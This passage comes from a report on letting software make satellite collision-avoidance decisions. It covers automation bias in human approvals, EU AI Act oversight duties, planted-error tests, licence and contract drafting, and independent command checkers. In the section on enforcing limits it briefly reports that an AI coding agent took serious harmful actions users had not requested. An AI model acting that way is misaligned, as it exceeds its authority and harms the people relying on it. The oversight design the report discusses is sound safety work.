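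Several differences could explain the gap between 14 and 60 per cent. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, so his participants soon had reason to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command. Yan also described each action in plain language and asked for only 18 decisions. The two studies used different people and tasks, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

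Another of Yan's findings bears on how Tarnside sorts its decisions. A separate group of 35 people wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked to approve each action individually. Choosing "ask" may have felt like a precaution, but it only postponed the decision. Participants in all three designs rated their control highly, so asking staff whether they feel in control is a poor test. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

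### The conditions that made a difference

A reviewer's knowledge of the subject seems to matter a great deal. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants corrected 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules.

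Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own jobs, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. This is encouraging for flight controllers, but 13 studies on different subjects can't establish how often automation bias would occur in satellite operations.

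Experts also reject correct advice from AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A reviewer who refuses good manoeuvres can leave a satellite in danger, so a test has to count wrongful refusals as well as missed errors.

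The design of an approval request can make human checking better or worse. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, and explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Tarnside could show the director three screened manoeuvres, ask her to choose one, and only then reveal the software's choice. Making refusals more work has the reverse effect. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer figures, right or wrong, when they had to type in the correct value for each one they rejected. A form that requires a written reason for refusing but not for approving could do the same at Tarnside.

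Bonuses and longer deadlines are less reliable remedies. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, reports that evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias and that the effect may depend on the task. A longer deadline may give Tarnside's director time to check the tracking data, but it doesn't ensure that she will.

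### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law that requires effective human oversight. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system while it is in use must be able to understand its limits, detect faults and remain aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. They must also be able to disregard an output and stop the system. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that, under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must give that person the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

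This rule is better than one that only requires someone to be on duty, because a powerless reviewer wouldn't satisfy it. But most of the rule concerns what the reviewer is able to do. Reviewers who know about automation bias can still be affected by it, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. A company whose reviewers missed most planted errors could argue that it gave them everything the article lists, and a regulator could reply that such oversight isn't effective. No authority has had to settle this, because these duties don't apply yet.

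The EU postponed the high-risk duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Some compliance guides, including myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, still give the old date of August 2026.

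It is unsettled whether Article 14 covers spacecraft control. Collision-avoidance software resembles a "safety component" under the amended definition quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, which includes components whose failure endangers people or property. But the software must also belong to a listed use or product for Article 14 to apply. Annex III lists critical infrastructure, which might include satellites that carry essential communications. The argument is much weaker for Tarnside, which sells images to a mapping firm. A cautious operator would get legal advice before December 2027. It could also run the test below whatever the answer, since the test costs little and would supply the evidence Green wanted.

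### A test for an operator or a regulator

The test centres on a deliberate error planted in a request that looks genuine. Someone outside the review team could prepare a manoeuvre calculated from yesterday's tracking data, or a retirement plan that leaves too little fuel to lower the orbit. A separate program must stop the request from reaching the satellite if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic avoided this danger by changing only the text its testers saw.

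Tarnside should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when, and promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. It should copy the errors from real incidents where possible, and vary their difficulty. Reviewers who expect tests may be more alert than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they ordinarily perform.

Planted errors don't explain why a reviewer missed something, so the test needs three other measures.

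| Measure | What to record | Sign of a formality | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The share that reviewers refuse | Reviewers refuse sound requests just as often | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time per approval | Time from opening the request to deciding, and which data the reviewer opened | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the data | A long look can still miss the error |
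| Refusals | The share of ordinary requests refused, by type and by hour | The rate is the same for routine and risky requests, or falls during a shift | Good software deserves few refusals |
| Information and authority | Whether the request contained the data needed, and what followed each refusal | The reviewer needs a manager's consent to refuse, or the software asks again until someone agrees | Staff may not admit that they feel unable to refuse |

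Review time is useful only for setting a minimum. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and they spent no longer on the items they judged correctly than on the others. But if a screening report takes three minutes to read, someone who approves it after ten seconds can't have reviewed it. A regulator could check approval times in the log without planting test cases.

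### 400 approvals with 20 planted errors

Suppose Tarnside's software refers unusual manoeuvres to a supervisor about once a day. Over a little more than a year, the supervisors decide 400 requests, 20 of which contain planted errors. They refuse six of those 20 and eight of the 380 genuine requests. The eight genuine requests they refused all turn out to be sound.

The supervisors approved 96.5 per cent of all requests, close to the figure for Claude Code. They were clearly paying some attention, because they refused 30 per cent of the planted errors and only 2 per cent of the sound requests. But they let the other 14 planted errors through. If the software makes a real mistake in one request in 100, the 380 genuine requests would contain about four mistakes, and the supervisors would catch roughly one.

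Twenty planted errors are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with six catches in 20, runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. Suppose approval is worthwhile if supervisors catch at least 16 per cent of errors, the figure calculated earlier for software updates. The best estimate, 30 per cent, is nearly twice that, but the low end of the interval is below it. Supervisors with a true catch rate of 16 per cent would catch six or more errors out of 20 about one time in 11.

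Tarnside should therefore keep the approval for now and continue testing. If later rounds give similar results and the total reaches 18 catches in 60, the range will narrow to about 19 to 43 per cent, and the approval will have passed the test. At one referral a day, that would take more than three years. Tarnside could reach that total sooner by adding simulator exercises, or a regulator could combine results from several operators that use similar software and screens.

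Tarnside should choose the number of planted errors before it starts, because a small test can't show much. With 20 errors, its supervisors would have to catch at least eight for the whole range to be above 16 per cent. If they caught none, the range would still extend to about 17 per cent, just too high to prove the approval worthless. With 40 errors and no catches, the range would extend only to about 9 per cent.

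Knowing which errors the supervisors missed may be more useful than knowing how many. Suppose ten of the planted errors were visible in the request itself, such as the wrong satellite, and ten could be found only by opening the tracking data. If all six errors the supervisors caught were visible in the request, they probably aren't opening the data. Tarnside could put the age of the data at the top of the request, or have a program reject anything calculated from old data, and then test again.

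If the catch rate stays too low after such changes, Tarnside should remove the approval without letting the software decide alone. Where a mistake would only waste fuel, Tarnside can replace the approval with a tighter limit or a second program. Where a mistake could endanger a crewed spacecraft, Tarnside should have a person make the decision.

Human approval of software updates is harder to test because there are so few updates. If Tarnside installs 20 a year and adds 10 more with planted errors, its engineers will learn to expect them. It would have to use exercises instead, and engineers who know that no satellite is at risk may review less carefully than they would for a real update.

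## Writing the licence condition and the operating procedure

Tarnside can now draft a new licence condition and a new operating procedure, but the licence has to change first because it still requires a controller on duty. The licence should contain anything the regulator would want the power to refuse, such as which decisions software may make and how near it may bring a satellite to a crewed spacecraft. Telephone numbers and shift patterns belong in the procedure, which Tarnside can change overnight. Each limit should appear in only one of the two documents, because if it appears in both, the two versions will soon differ.

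### A replacement condition

Tarnside could propose this wording, in which the periods are illustrative:

1. The licensee may let software make the decisions marked "delegated" in the attached decision schedule, within the operating limits stated there. Software may make no other decision.
2. A decision marked "approval" takes effect only after the person named in the schedule has agreed to it. That person may refuse without anyone's consent.
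3. The licensee shall name an accountable person and a deputy. They answer to the regulator for every decision in the schedule and may suspend any delegation at any time.
4. A system that the deciding software cannot alter shall check every command against the operating limits and block any command outside them.
5. If the software reaches a limit, lacks current tracking data or loses contact with a satellite, it shall follow the fallback in the schedule.
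6. The licensee shall record every decision, including a decision to do nothing, in enough detail for another person to reconstruct it. It shall keep each record for five years.
7. The licensee shall notify the regulator 15 days before it installs software that would decide differently, and shall not install it if the regulator objects. It may install an urgent fix at once and notify the regulator the same day.
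8. Each delegation expires after 12 months. The regulator may suspend it sooner.
9. The duty to have a controller on duty does not apply to a delegated decision. If a delegation ends, the duty returns after 72 hours. Until then the software may continue to make avoidance manoeuvres, unless the regulator orders otherwise.

### Limits, and the people behind them

The schedule needs limits in units that a computer can check, such as grams of fuel, hours since the last tracking data, or satellites moved per hour. It also needs limits on totals. If software may raise an orbit by 500 metres per manoeuvre with no weekly limit, ten manoeuvres can leave a satellite five kilometres from where other operators expect it.

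If nobody answers, the software's response should depend on whether the limit protects Tarnside or outsiders. A fuel limit protects Tarnside's own money, so the satellite should make a safe manoeuvre even if that exceeds the limit. A minimum distance from crewed spacecraft protects the crew, so the software should keep the satellite outside that distance until a person agrees to let it closer.

The accountable person in clause 3 is the head of operations, who may suspend a delegation but doesn't have to take calls at 03:00. Those calls go to the collision-avoidance contact, whose details every satellite licensee must file under the FCC's new Part 100 rules. NASA, SpaceX and others had asked for a contact available at all hours, and some wanted one who could make operational decisions. The FCC's explanation of the rule mentions the contact but not the hours. Tarnside should list the on-call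 flight director and give her the power to stop the software, so that a worried operator of a nearby satellite reaches someone who can do more than take a message.

### Enforcing limits outside the software

In 2026 Anthropic reported that its coding agent had sometimes taken serious harmful actions that users had not requested. A written limit alone therefore can't keep an AI agent within its authority, so Clause 4 requires a separate checker. The deciding software would propose a command, and the checker would sign it if it is within the limits and block it if not. The satellites would accept only commands with a valid digital signature, and only the checker would hold the signing key. The people who tune the deciding software shouldn't be able to edit the limits.

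In his Kratos podcast interview, Bernal Allende similarly recommends an independent subsystem that can veto a decision but not replace it with its own. This keeps it clear which system made each decision. However, blocking a manoeuvre can leave two satellites on a collision course, so clause 5 requires a fallback, which could be the last manoeuvre that passed every check.

He also suggests thresholds that automatically move a system to stricter supervision. For example, Tarnside could suspend the delegation and wake the head of operations if the checker blocks three commands in a day. The blocked commands do no harm, but they show that the software keeps choosing actions it isn't allowed to take.

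Wrong tracking data can still get a bad manoeuvre past the checker, so somebody has to look at samples of what the software did.

### Records, and hardware that nobody can inspect

Bernal Allende distinguishes explaining a decision in plain language, which may be impossible with a complex model, from tracing it, which he would make compulsory. To trace one of Tarnside's manoeuvres, an investigator would need the software version and its settings, the tracking data, the other operators' paths, the manoeuvres the software considered, the checker's result, and every message sent or acknowledged. The record should also show when each piece of data arrived. In the imagined collision with Pellworth's weather satellite, the outcome depended on a path the software had downloaded at 20:00, which would not have appeared in a log of commands alone. At a megabyte per record, 8,400 manoeuvres a year would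 take up less than nine gigabytes.

Tarnside also has to show that it hasn't edited the log. An article in The Space Review proposes that military satellites record each decision made out of contact in a form nobody can alter, for commanders to audit once contact returns. A common method is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who changes an entry then has to recalculate all the later codes. If Tarnside sent the regulator the last code of each day, the regulator could tell if Tarnside later changed that day's entries. The code reveals nothing about the customer's images.

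Missing records need their own rule. Bernal Allende would presume that every decision made during a gap in the log is invalid until the operator proves otherwise. "Invalid" is unclear when applied to a manoeuvre that has already happened, so it would be clearer to presume that the software broke its limits during the gap and let Tarnside rebut this with other evidence, such as independent tracking. Onboard records can be lost with the satellite, so the ground system should store the inputs to each decision before it sends the command.

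*When Satellites Think for Themselves* (National Law Review, 2026), an article for lawyers about computing in orbit, points out that nobody can examine an orbiting satellite's hardware, watch it work in real time or confirm that an operator has deleted data. Security assessments therefore rely on remote analysis and what the operator reports. The article recommends certification before launch and remote attestation. In typical attestation, a protected chip calculates a code from the software the satellite is running, signs it and sends it to the ground, where the regulator compares it with the code of the certified version. This proves which software is running but not that it decides well, and satellites already in orbit may lack the chip.

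The difficulty is smaller for Tarnside than for an orbiting data centre. The software that makes its decisions runs in the control centre, which an inspector can visit. The article treats satellites as hard to update after launch, but Tarnside installs updates in orbit. Others also track satellites, so a change of orbit can't stay hidden for long. A regulator could compare Tarnside's log with the US squadron's catalogue and ask about any manoeuvre that appears in only one of them. The comparison would not reveal a warning that the software wrongly dismissed, so the regulator would have to rerun some of the dismissed warnings on the control-centre software.

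### When the software changes or the permission ends

Clause 7 works only if Tarnside can tell which changes matter. Tarnside could run last year's logged conjunctions through the new version and count the decisions that differ. A change to the screen layout would alter none. If a retrained model altered 84 of 8,400 manoeuvres, Tarnside would send the regulator those 84 cases with its notice. The log contains only situations that have already happened, so Tarnside should add some invented ones.

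Part 100 has several models for when an operator must give notice. A licensee must report a significant change to its debris plan within 30 days. That would be too late for Tarnside's software, because at Starlink's rate its fleet would make about 690 manoeuvres in that time. An earth station operator may start communicating with an additional satellite system once it has filed a notice, but must stop immediately if the FCC objects within 15 days. That arrangement suits urgent fixes. For ordinary changes, the FCC should have its 15 days to object before Tarnside installs the software.

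Part 100 licences last 20 years by default, far longer than anyone can vouch for software, so the delegation needs an earlier expiry date. A useful model is the FCC's special temporary authority, which lasts at most 180 days, or 60 if the FCC hasn't put the request out for public notice. It continues past its end date if the holder has applied for identical full authority at least 15 days before that date. Tarnside should ask for similar protection when it renews, so that the delegation doesn't lapse because the regulator is slow.

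The FCC's temporary authority also ends automatically if the holder breaks any condition. Tarnside should not accept that rule, because one late report could mean that nobody is allowed to move 200 satellites that night. The 72 hours in clause 9 give the company time to bring controllers back. If the software is the problem, the regulator can order Tarnside to return to the previous version or to have a person approve each manoeuvre. Tarnside therefore needs to keep the previous version ready and enough trained people on call.

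### Certifying authority in advance

Neighbouring operators can't see Tarnside's schedule. In a written interview with Kratos, Bernal Allende proposes that operators have each system's authority certified before deployment and entered in a public register. An entry would list the system's priorities, how much it may decide alone, its constraints, and when a person can override it. Within the registered scope, the system's acts would be valid without live approval, and the operator could not disown them. Outside that scope, the operator would be liable even if the act had done some good.

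The main benefit is that others could rely on what the software does. When Tarnside's software claims a conjunction at 02:00, the other operator could check that the claim binds the company. After a collision, a claimant could compare the manoeuvre with the registered limits and wouldn't have to work out why the software chose it. Bernal Allende also expects operators to describe their systems honestly, because an operator that registers too little authority can't use its software to settle anything with others, and one that registers too much has to honour whatever the software agrees to.

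Liability for helpful acts is the hardest part to defend. If Tarnside registered a fuel limit of 40 grams and its software used 45 to save both satellites, Bernal Allende would still hold Tarnside liable, because uncertified behaviour makes a system unpredictable to everyone else. That concern is real, since a neighbour may have planned around the limit. But the rule gives operators a reason to program their software to accept a collision rather than exceed the limit. They could avoid this problem by registering a higher emergency limit, with a duty to report every use of it.

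Publishing a system's behaviour also has drawbacks. If the register shows that Tarnside always gives way, its neighbours have less reason to save their own fuel for manoeuvres. Operators may regard their settings as trade secrets, and governments are unlikely to publish how military satellites respond to an approach, although Bernal Allende wants more transparency from systems with near-military functions. A register entry only records what the software may do, so the limits still need enforcement, and each significant update would need a new certificate.

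Bernal Allende would judge a decision by whether it fell within the range the system's design permitted, given the data and constraints at the time. He rejects asking whether a human would have made the same choice. His test suits the narrow question of whether an act bound the operator. It is a poor test of fault, because a badly designed system could easily pass it, so regulators should still judge fault by comparison with a competent controller.

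Nobody runs such a register yet. Bernal Allende calls his proposed version IURUS, which is also the name of his consulting firm, so he has an interest in the idea. He warned on the podcast that whoever controls the logging standard "controls what counts as evidence", which is a good reason not to leave the register to any company whose clients are listed in it.

Several organisations could run it. Mondaq reports that the US Office of Space Commerce has called for interest in certifying novel space activities, and the FCC says it will include those certifications in its licences as far as it can. That scheme is voluntary and meant for missions that existing rules don't clearly cover, so it may exclude an ordinary imaging fleet. The FCC is also asking whether to certify private tracking services that would receive operators' predicted paths, and whether those services should have to share the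 data for free. Such a service could add a few lines about each operator's software to the paths it already distributes.

National Law Review suggests registration with an international body before launch. Bernal Allende doubts that a comprehensive treaty is achievable and would begin with willing countries and companies. Those countries would then have to accept one another's register entries, which may be difficult. WH Partners reports that the European Parliament's industry committee wants EU recognition of another country's space rules to last four years, renewable for one more, and to depend on reciprocal market access.

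A modest version could start with national regulators, each publishing five facts from every licence: which commitments the software may make, how the operator confirms them, whom to telephone, when the software last changed, and when the delegation expires. This would provide most of the benefit without exposing thresholds or fuel reserves.

### Settling who moves

Two automated operators need a rule that gives both the same answer even if their messages fail. Tarnside could agree this one with its neighbours:

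- The operator that first claims the conjunction, with a screened manoeuvre ready, moves its satellite. The other holds its course.
- If neither has claimed it an hour before the earlier of the two satellites' last useful contacts, the catalogue numbers decide. If the numbers add up to an even total, the satellite with the higher number moves. If the total is odd, the one with the lower number moves.
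- An operator that has claimed and then can't move withdraws its claim at once and telephones the other.

The catalogue rule is deliberately arbitrary. A rule based on spare fuel or the value of the mission would be fairer, but each side would need facts that only the other has. Both sides can look up catalogue numbers in advance, so they reach the same result without exchanging messages. Always moving the satellite with the higher number would put the burden on newer satellites, so the odd-or-even step spreads it. The rule doesn't work for a newly launched satellite without a number, or for one that can't manoeuvre.

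Bernal Allende would resolve conflicting interpretations afterwards. Primary liability would fall on the system whose interpretation led furthest from the best outcome, if that interpretation was unreasonable. The two operators would first have to agree on what the best outcome was, and they may not agree if they value fuel and service differently.

The licence has to allow for such agreements. Under Part 100, an operator that receives a conjunction warning must take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk. If two operators took that literally, both might move. Tarnside should ask its regulator to confirm that an operator satisfies the duty by holding course once another operator has claimed the manoeuvre.

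If the other side relies on staff, a late message may reach nobody. Bernal Allende warns that a fast system's time to act may run out before a slower operator has registered the risk. The rule should therefore base its deadline on the slower operator's response time. Suppose Pellworth promises to answer messages within eight hours, and its last useful contact with its satellite is at 02:30. The deadline is 18:30 the evening before. If an operator has claimed the conjunction by then, that operator moves. If nobody has, the automated operator moves, because it can still act, and Pellworth's controller can hold course without reading another message.

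This settles which operator will move, hours before anyone has the best tracking data, but it doesn't settle the details of the manoeuvre. Tarnside can refine its manoeuvre until its own last contact, so it loses little by committing early. If its thruster fails after 18:30, its staff have to telephone Pellworth's duty officer, so Pellworth's licence needs to require somebody on call who will answer.

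### One conjunction under two rules

The schedule's entry for an ordinary avoidance manoeuvre, a delegated decision, might read:

> The software may choose an avoidance manoeuvre and send the command without asking anyone if:
> - tracking data no more than eight hours old put the chance of a collision above 1 in 10,000;
> - the manoeuvre lowers that chance to 1 in 100,000 or less;
> - a screening in the previous 30 minutes shows no new conjunction above 1 in 100,000;
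> - the satellite will stay at least 50 kilometres from any crewed spacecraft for the next seven days;
> - the software has moved no more than five satellites in the past hour; and
> - the software has posted the new path to the shared service.
>
> The head of operations is responsible for these manoeuvres.

The entry for an approval decision might read:

> If the manoeuvre would bring the satellite within 50 kilometres of a crewed spacecraft, the software shall request approval from the on-call flight director at least four hours before the last useful contact, or at once if less time remains. The request shall show the age of the tracking data, the manoeuvres that have passed screening, and what the software will do if the director does not answer. The director may approve the manoeuvre, order another that has passed screening, or refuse without anyone's consent. If the director refuses,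 or has not answered by 15 minutes before the last useful contact, the software shall make the screened manoeuvre that most reduces the chance of a collision while keeping the satellite at least 50 kilometres from any crewed spacecraft. The head of operations is accountable for the request and the fallback.

Suppose one of Tarnside's satellites will pass Pellworth's weather satellite at 06:00 on Friday. Tarnside has contacts at 22:00 and 02:00, and plans to fire the thruster at 03:00.

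| Time | If the best manoeuvre stays clear of crewed spacecraft | If the best manoeuvre passes near one |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 14:00 | The chance of a collision is 1 in 8,000. The software claims the conjunction with a screened manoeuvre ready | The same |
| 18:30 | The deadline passes. Tarnside will move and Pellworth holds course | The same |
| 21:30 | New data raise the chance to 1 in 2,000. The software finds a manoeuvre within its limits | The software finds a good manoeuvre only near the crewed spacecraft, and asks the director |
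| 21:50 | Nobody needs to do anything | The director reads the request and telephones the spacecraft's control centre |
| 22:00 | The software posts a provisional manoeuvre and sends it to the satellite | The software posts the fallback manoeuvre and sends it to the satellite |
| 22:40 | Nobody needs to do anything | The control centre has no objection, and the director approves |
| Friday 01:45 | The software fetches the latest paths, recalculates, screens the result and posts it | The same, within the distance the director approved |
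| 02:00 | The checker signs the new command, which replaces the provisional one | The same, after the checker confirms the approval |
| 03:00 | The satellite climbs | The satellite climbs |
| 06:00 | The two satellites pass safely | The two satellites pass safely |
| 09:00 | The head of operations reads a summary of the night | The head of operations also sees the request and the answer |

The command sent at 22:00 is the fallback for lost contact. If the 02:00 contact fails, the satellite still moves at 03:00, using data a few hours older. Both operators already know its path because the software posted it.

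If the director had slept through the request, the satellite would have made the smaller manoeuvre. Suppose that lowered the chance of a collision to 1 in 8,000. With 42 million dollars' worth of satellites at risk, the expected loss would be 5,250 dollars, compared with 420 if the director approves. Waking her is worth about 4,800 dollars on these figures, far more than the 42 dollars at stake in an ordinary manoeuvre. She also asks the people responsible for the crew, which the software can't easily do.

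### Common drafting errors

"Human in the loop" is the most common error, because the phrase gives nobody the power to refuse. Other errors are harder to spot.

| Wording | What goes wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "A human in the loop shall oversee manoeuvres" | Nobody can refuse anything | "The on-call flight director may refuse any manoeuvre marked 'approval'" |
| "The software shall seek approval" | Nobody knows what happens if no answer comes | Add a deadline and a fallback |
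| "The software shall keep a safe distance" | The checker can't measure "safe" | A distance in kilometres, and the source of the data |
| "AI systems shall not send commands" | The supplier can call its product something else | List the commands that no software may send alone |
| "The licensee shall report material changes" | The licensee decides what is material | Report any version that decides differently on last year's cases |
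| "Version 4.2 may make manoeuvres" | An urgent security fix breaks the licence | "Any version notified under clause 7" |
| "The licensee shall report within 24 hours" | The period might start when the software detects the event or when staff read the alert | "Within 24 hours of the time in the software's log" |

An operator can also get every clause right but overlook conflicts with its other documents. If images had been due at 03:00 that Friday, the software could have complied with the new licence and still breached the customer contract, which requires a telephone call first.

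## Rewriting contract terms that rely on an authorised person

Tarnside's contract with the mapping firm requires a telephone call and an agreed time before any manoeuvre that interrupts imaging. If the two companies' software agreed on the time at 02:00, while no one was awake, courts in many countries could hold both companies to it, because general law has allowed machines to make contracts for about 30 years. The contract is the bigger obstacle, since most of its clauses depend on a named person or someone with a specified job title.

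### Whether software can make a binding contract

Under section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, as worded in the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start or respond to actions independently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Act. Its drafters explained that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and the effect of most mistakes.

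The Act also protects people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. If the mapping firm's duty officer types the wrong date into Tarnside's form and gets no chance to correct it, she can probably undo the result, provided she acts promptly and her firm hasn't benefited. No contract can remove that right, so Tarnside's form should ask her to confirm the date.

The UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no legal force until a state enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was. If they haven't, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, and the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Either way, an unexpected result doesn't change whose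 act it was.

The optional Article 8 adds an exception. Suppose Tarnside's software offers the mapping firm a year of free images as compensation for a one-hour interruption. The firm couldn't rely on the offer if Tarnside could not reasonably have expected it and the firm should have known that. The firm could probably rely on a credit that was just generous.

UNCITRAL considered a further rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts, but left the question to judges. Singapore's highest court had already faced it in a dispute between Quoine, which ran an exchange for digital tokens, and B2C2, a trader. An error in Quoine's software gave B2C2 a windfall, and Quoine reversed the completed trades. This was a breach of contract, according to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021). Quoine argued that the trades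 rested on a mistake, so it mattered what B2C2 had known, but B2C2's software had traded by itself.

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) examined what the programmer, or the person running the algorithm, knew from the time it was written until the contract was made. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and meant to exploit the mistake. The test could also cover someone who learned of the mistake later and left the software running to profit from it. The court was discussing deterministic algorithms, which follow set rules. If Tarnside's software had learned its behaviour from data, a programmer's intentions would be less useful as evidence, and a court might rely more on test results and on what staff noticed afterwards.

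A company can also be liable for what its software tells people. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, while another page of the airline's website said he couldn't. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. A small claims decision carries little weight elsewhere, but the mapping firm could use the same reasoning. If Tarnside's software told the firm that imaging would continue tonight, a correct timetable on Tarnside's website would be a poor defence. The airline also lost its contractual defence because it never produced the relevant terms, so Tarnside should keep every version of its decision schedule.

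An important case on AI agents involves Perplexity, an AI company whose browser has an agent that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told the company to keep its agents away. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court considered the agent a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* stresses that Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's browser but never communicated with Amazon's servers.

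On similar reasoning, a supplier that sent manoeuvre commands from its own servers straight to a ground station might count as the one acting, while a supplier whose software ran in Tarnside's control centre would not. The comparison is loose, because the court interpreted one computer-crime law and its Californian equivalent and left negligence claims open. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a finding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, not a final judgment.

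### Who may agree for each company

The customer contract says, "Only the Authorised Representatives named in Schedule 1 may agree a change." If software agrees a new imaging time, either company can later call the agreement unauthorised. But a company that accepted the benefit after learning of the deal may still be bound, under a rule lawyers call ratification. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* reports that Bridget McCormack, who heads an arbitration body, and the law professor David Hoffman expect ratification to bind companies to some contracts their AI agents negotiate.

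Online sellers usually assume that a logged-in customer who clicks "buy" has authority to do so. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* points out that this assumption weakens when an agent acts on broad instructions or inferred preferences. The contract should therefore state the software's authority:

> A party may act through the software named in the decision schedule. The software's act binds that party if the schedule marks the decision "delegated", the act is within the operating limits, and the message carries the party's digital signature. Any other act by software binds the party only after that party's Authorised Representative confirms it.

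The mapping firm can't check limits it hasn't seen. Tarnside should attach the limits that affect the customer, such as the longest interruption the software may agree to and the largest credit it may offer. If Tarnside kept these secret, it could use the clause to escape any bargain it disliked.

The Singapore court refused to give the parties a "last look" at their trades, because they had chosen to deal by algorithm and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Tarnside can bargain for one:

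> Either party may cancel an agreement that its software made within four hours, unless the other party has already acted on it.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) notes that executives of US public companies must certify their companies' internal controls, and that it is unclear whether an AI agent's operating parameters would count as a control. The schedule should also record who approved each limit and when, because a large customer's auditors may need a person to question.

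### Named staff and telephone calls

Another clause forbids Tarnside to replace its flight director without the customer's consent. The mapping firm presumably wanted this because it trusted her judgement. Once software plans the manoeuvres, Tarnside could keep her and still change everything the customer was relying on. The replacement covers both the person and the software:

> Tarnside shall give the customer 30 days' notice before it replaces the accountable person. It shall give 15 days' notice before it installs software that would have changed more than one in 100 of last year's imaging interruptions, or same-day notice of an urgent fix. The customer may end the contract if the change would materially reduce the images it receives.

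"Materially" is vague, and the parties could replace it with a percentage once they have a year of figures.

The clause that requires a call to the duty officer fails when either side has nobody on duty. Putting an email address in its place could be unfair to the customer. Under the US Act, unless the parties agree otherwise, a message has arrived once it enters a system the recipient has designated and can retrieve it from, even if no individual knows it is there. An automatic acknowledgement proves that something arrived but not what it contained. Tarnside could propose:

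> Tarnside shall send notice of each interruption to the address in the decision schedule as soon as its software has chosen the manoeuvre. The notice takes effect when the customer's system repeats back the satellite, the start time and the expected length. If no correct reply arrives within 15 minutes, Tarnside shall telephone the customer's on-call number, and may use its software to make the call. Tarnside need not wait for a reply before carrying out an avoidance manoeuvre.

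### Consent to a manoeuvre

The words "agree a time" let the customer protect a valuable image, but they also give it a veto over a manoeuvre meant to prevent a collision. The two should be separate:

> Tarnside does not need the customer's consent for an avoidance manoeuvre. Before a routine orbit correction, Tarnside shall offer three start times at least 24 hours ahead. The customer or its software may choose one. If neither has chosen within 12 hours, Tarnside may use the first. Tarnside shall credit the customer for every ordered image it loses, at the rate in Schedule 3.

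Without the credit, the customer would bear the loss when the software saves fuel by interrupting more images. Tarnside could also be tempted to call a routine correction an avoidance manoeuvre. To prevent this, the contract can define an avoidance manoeuvre as one made when the tracking service puts the chance of a collision above 1 in 10,000. Article 6 of the model law would uphold such a term even though the service's figures change constantly, and the guide gives an object's location as an example of changing data.

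### The customer's "go" before a launch

When Tarnside buys a launch, the contract might require Tarnside's launch manager to confirm, 30 minutes before lift-off, that the satellites are ready. If software sends the confirmation, the launch company can't be sure that Tarnside has accepted the satellites' condition. If the manager just reads "go" from a screen that software has turned green, her confirmation adds nothing to the software's assessment.

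A rocket can usually wait, so this is a good place to keep a person. Stopping and continuing deserve different treatment:

> Tarnside's software may report "no-go" at any time before the cut-off in the decision schedule. Only Tarnside's launch manager may report "go". The launch company shall treat silence as "no-go". By reporting "go", Tarnside confirms that the satellites are ready and accepts no other risk.

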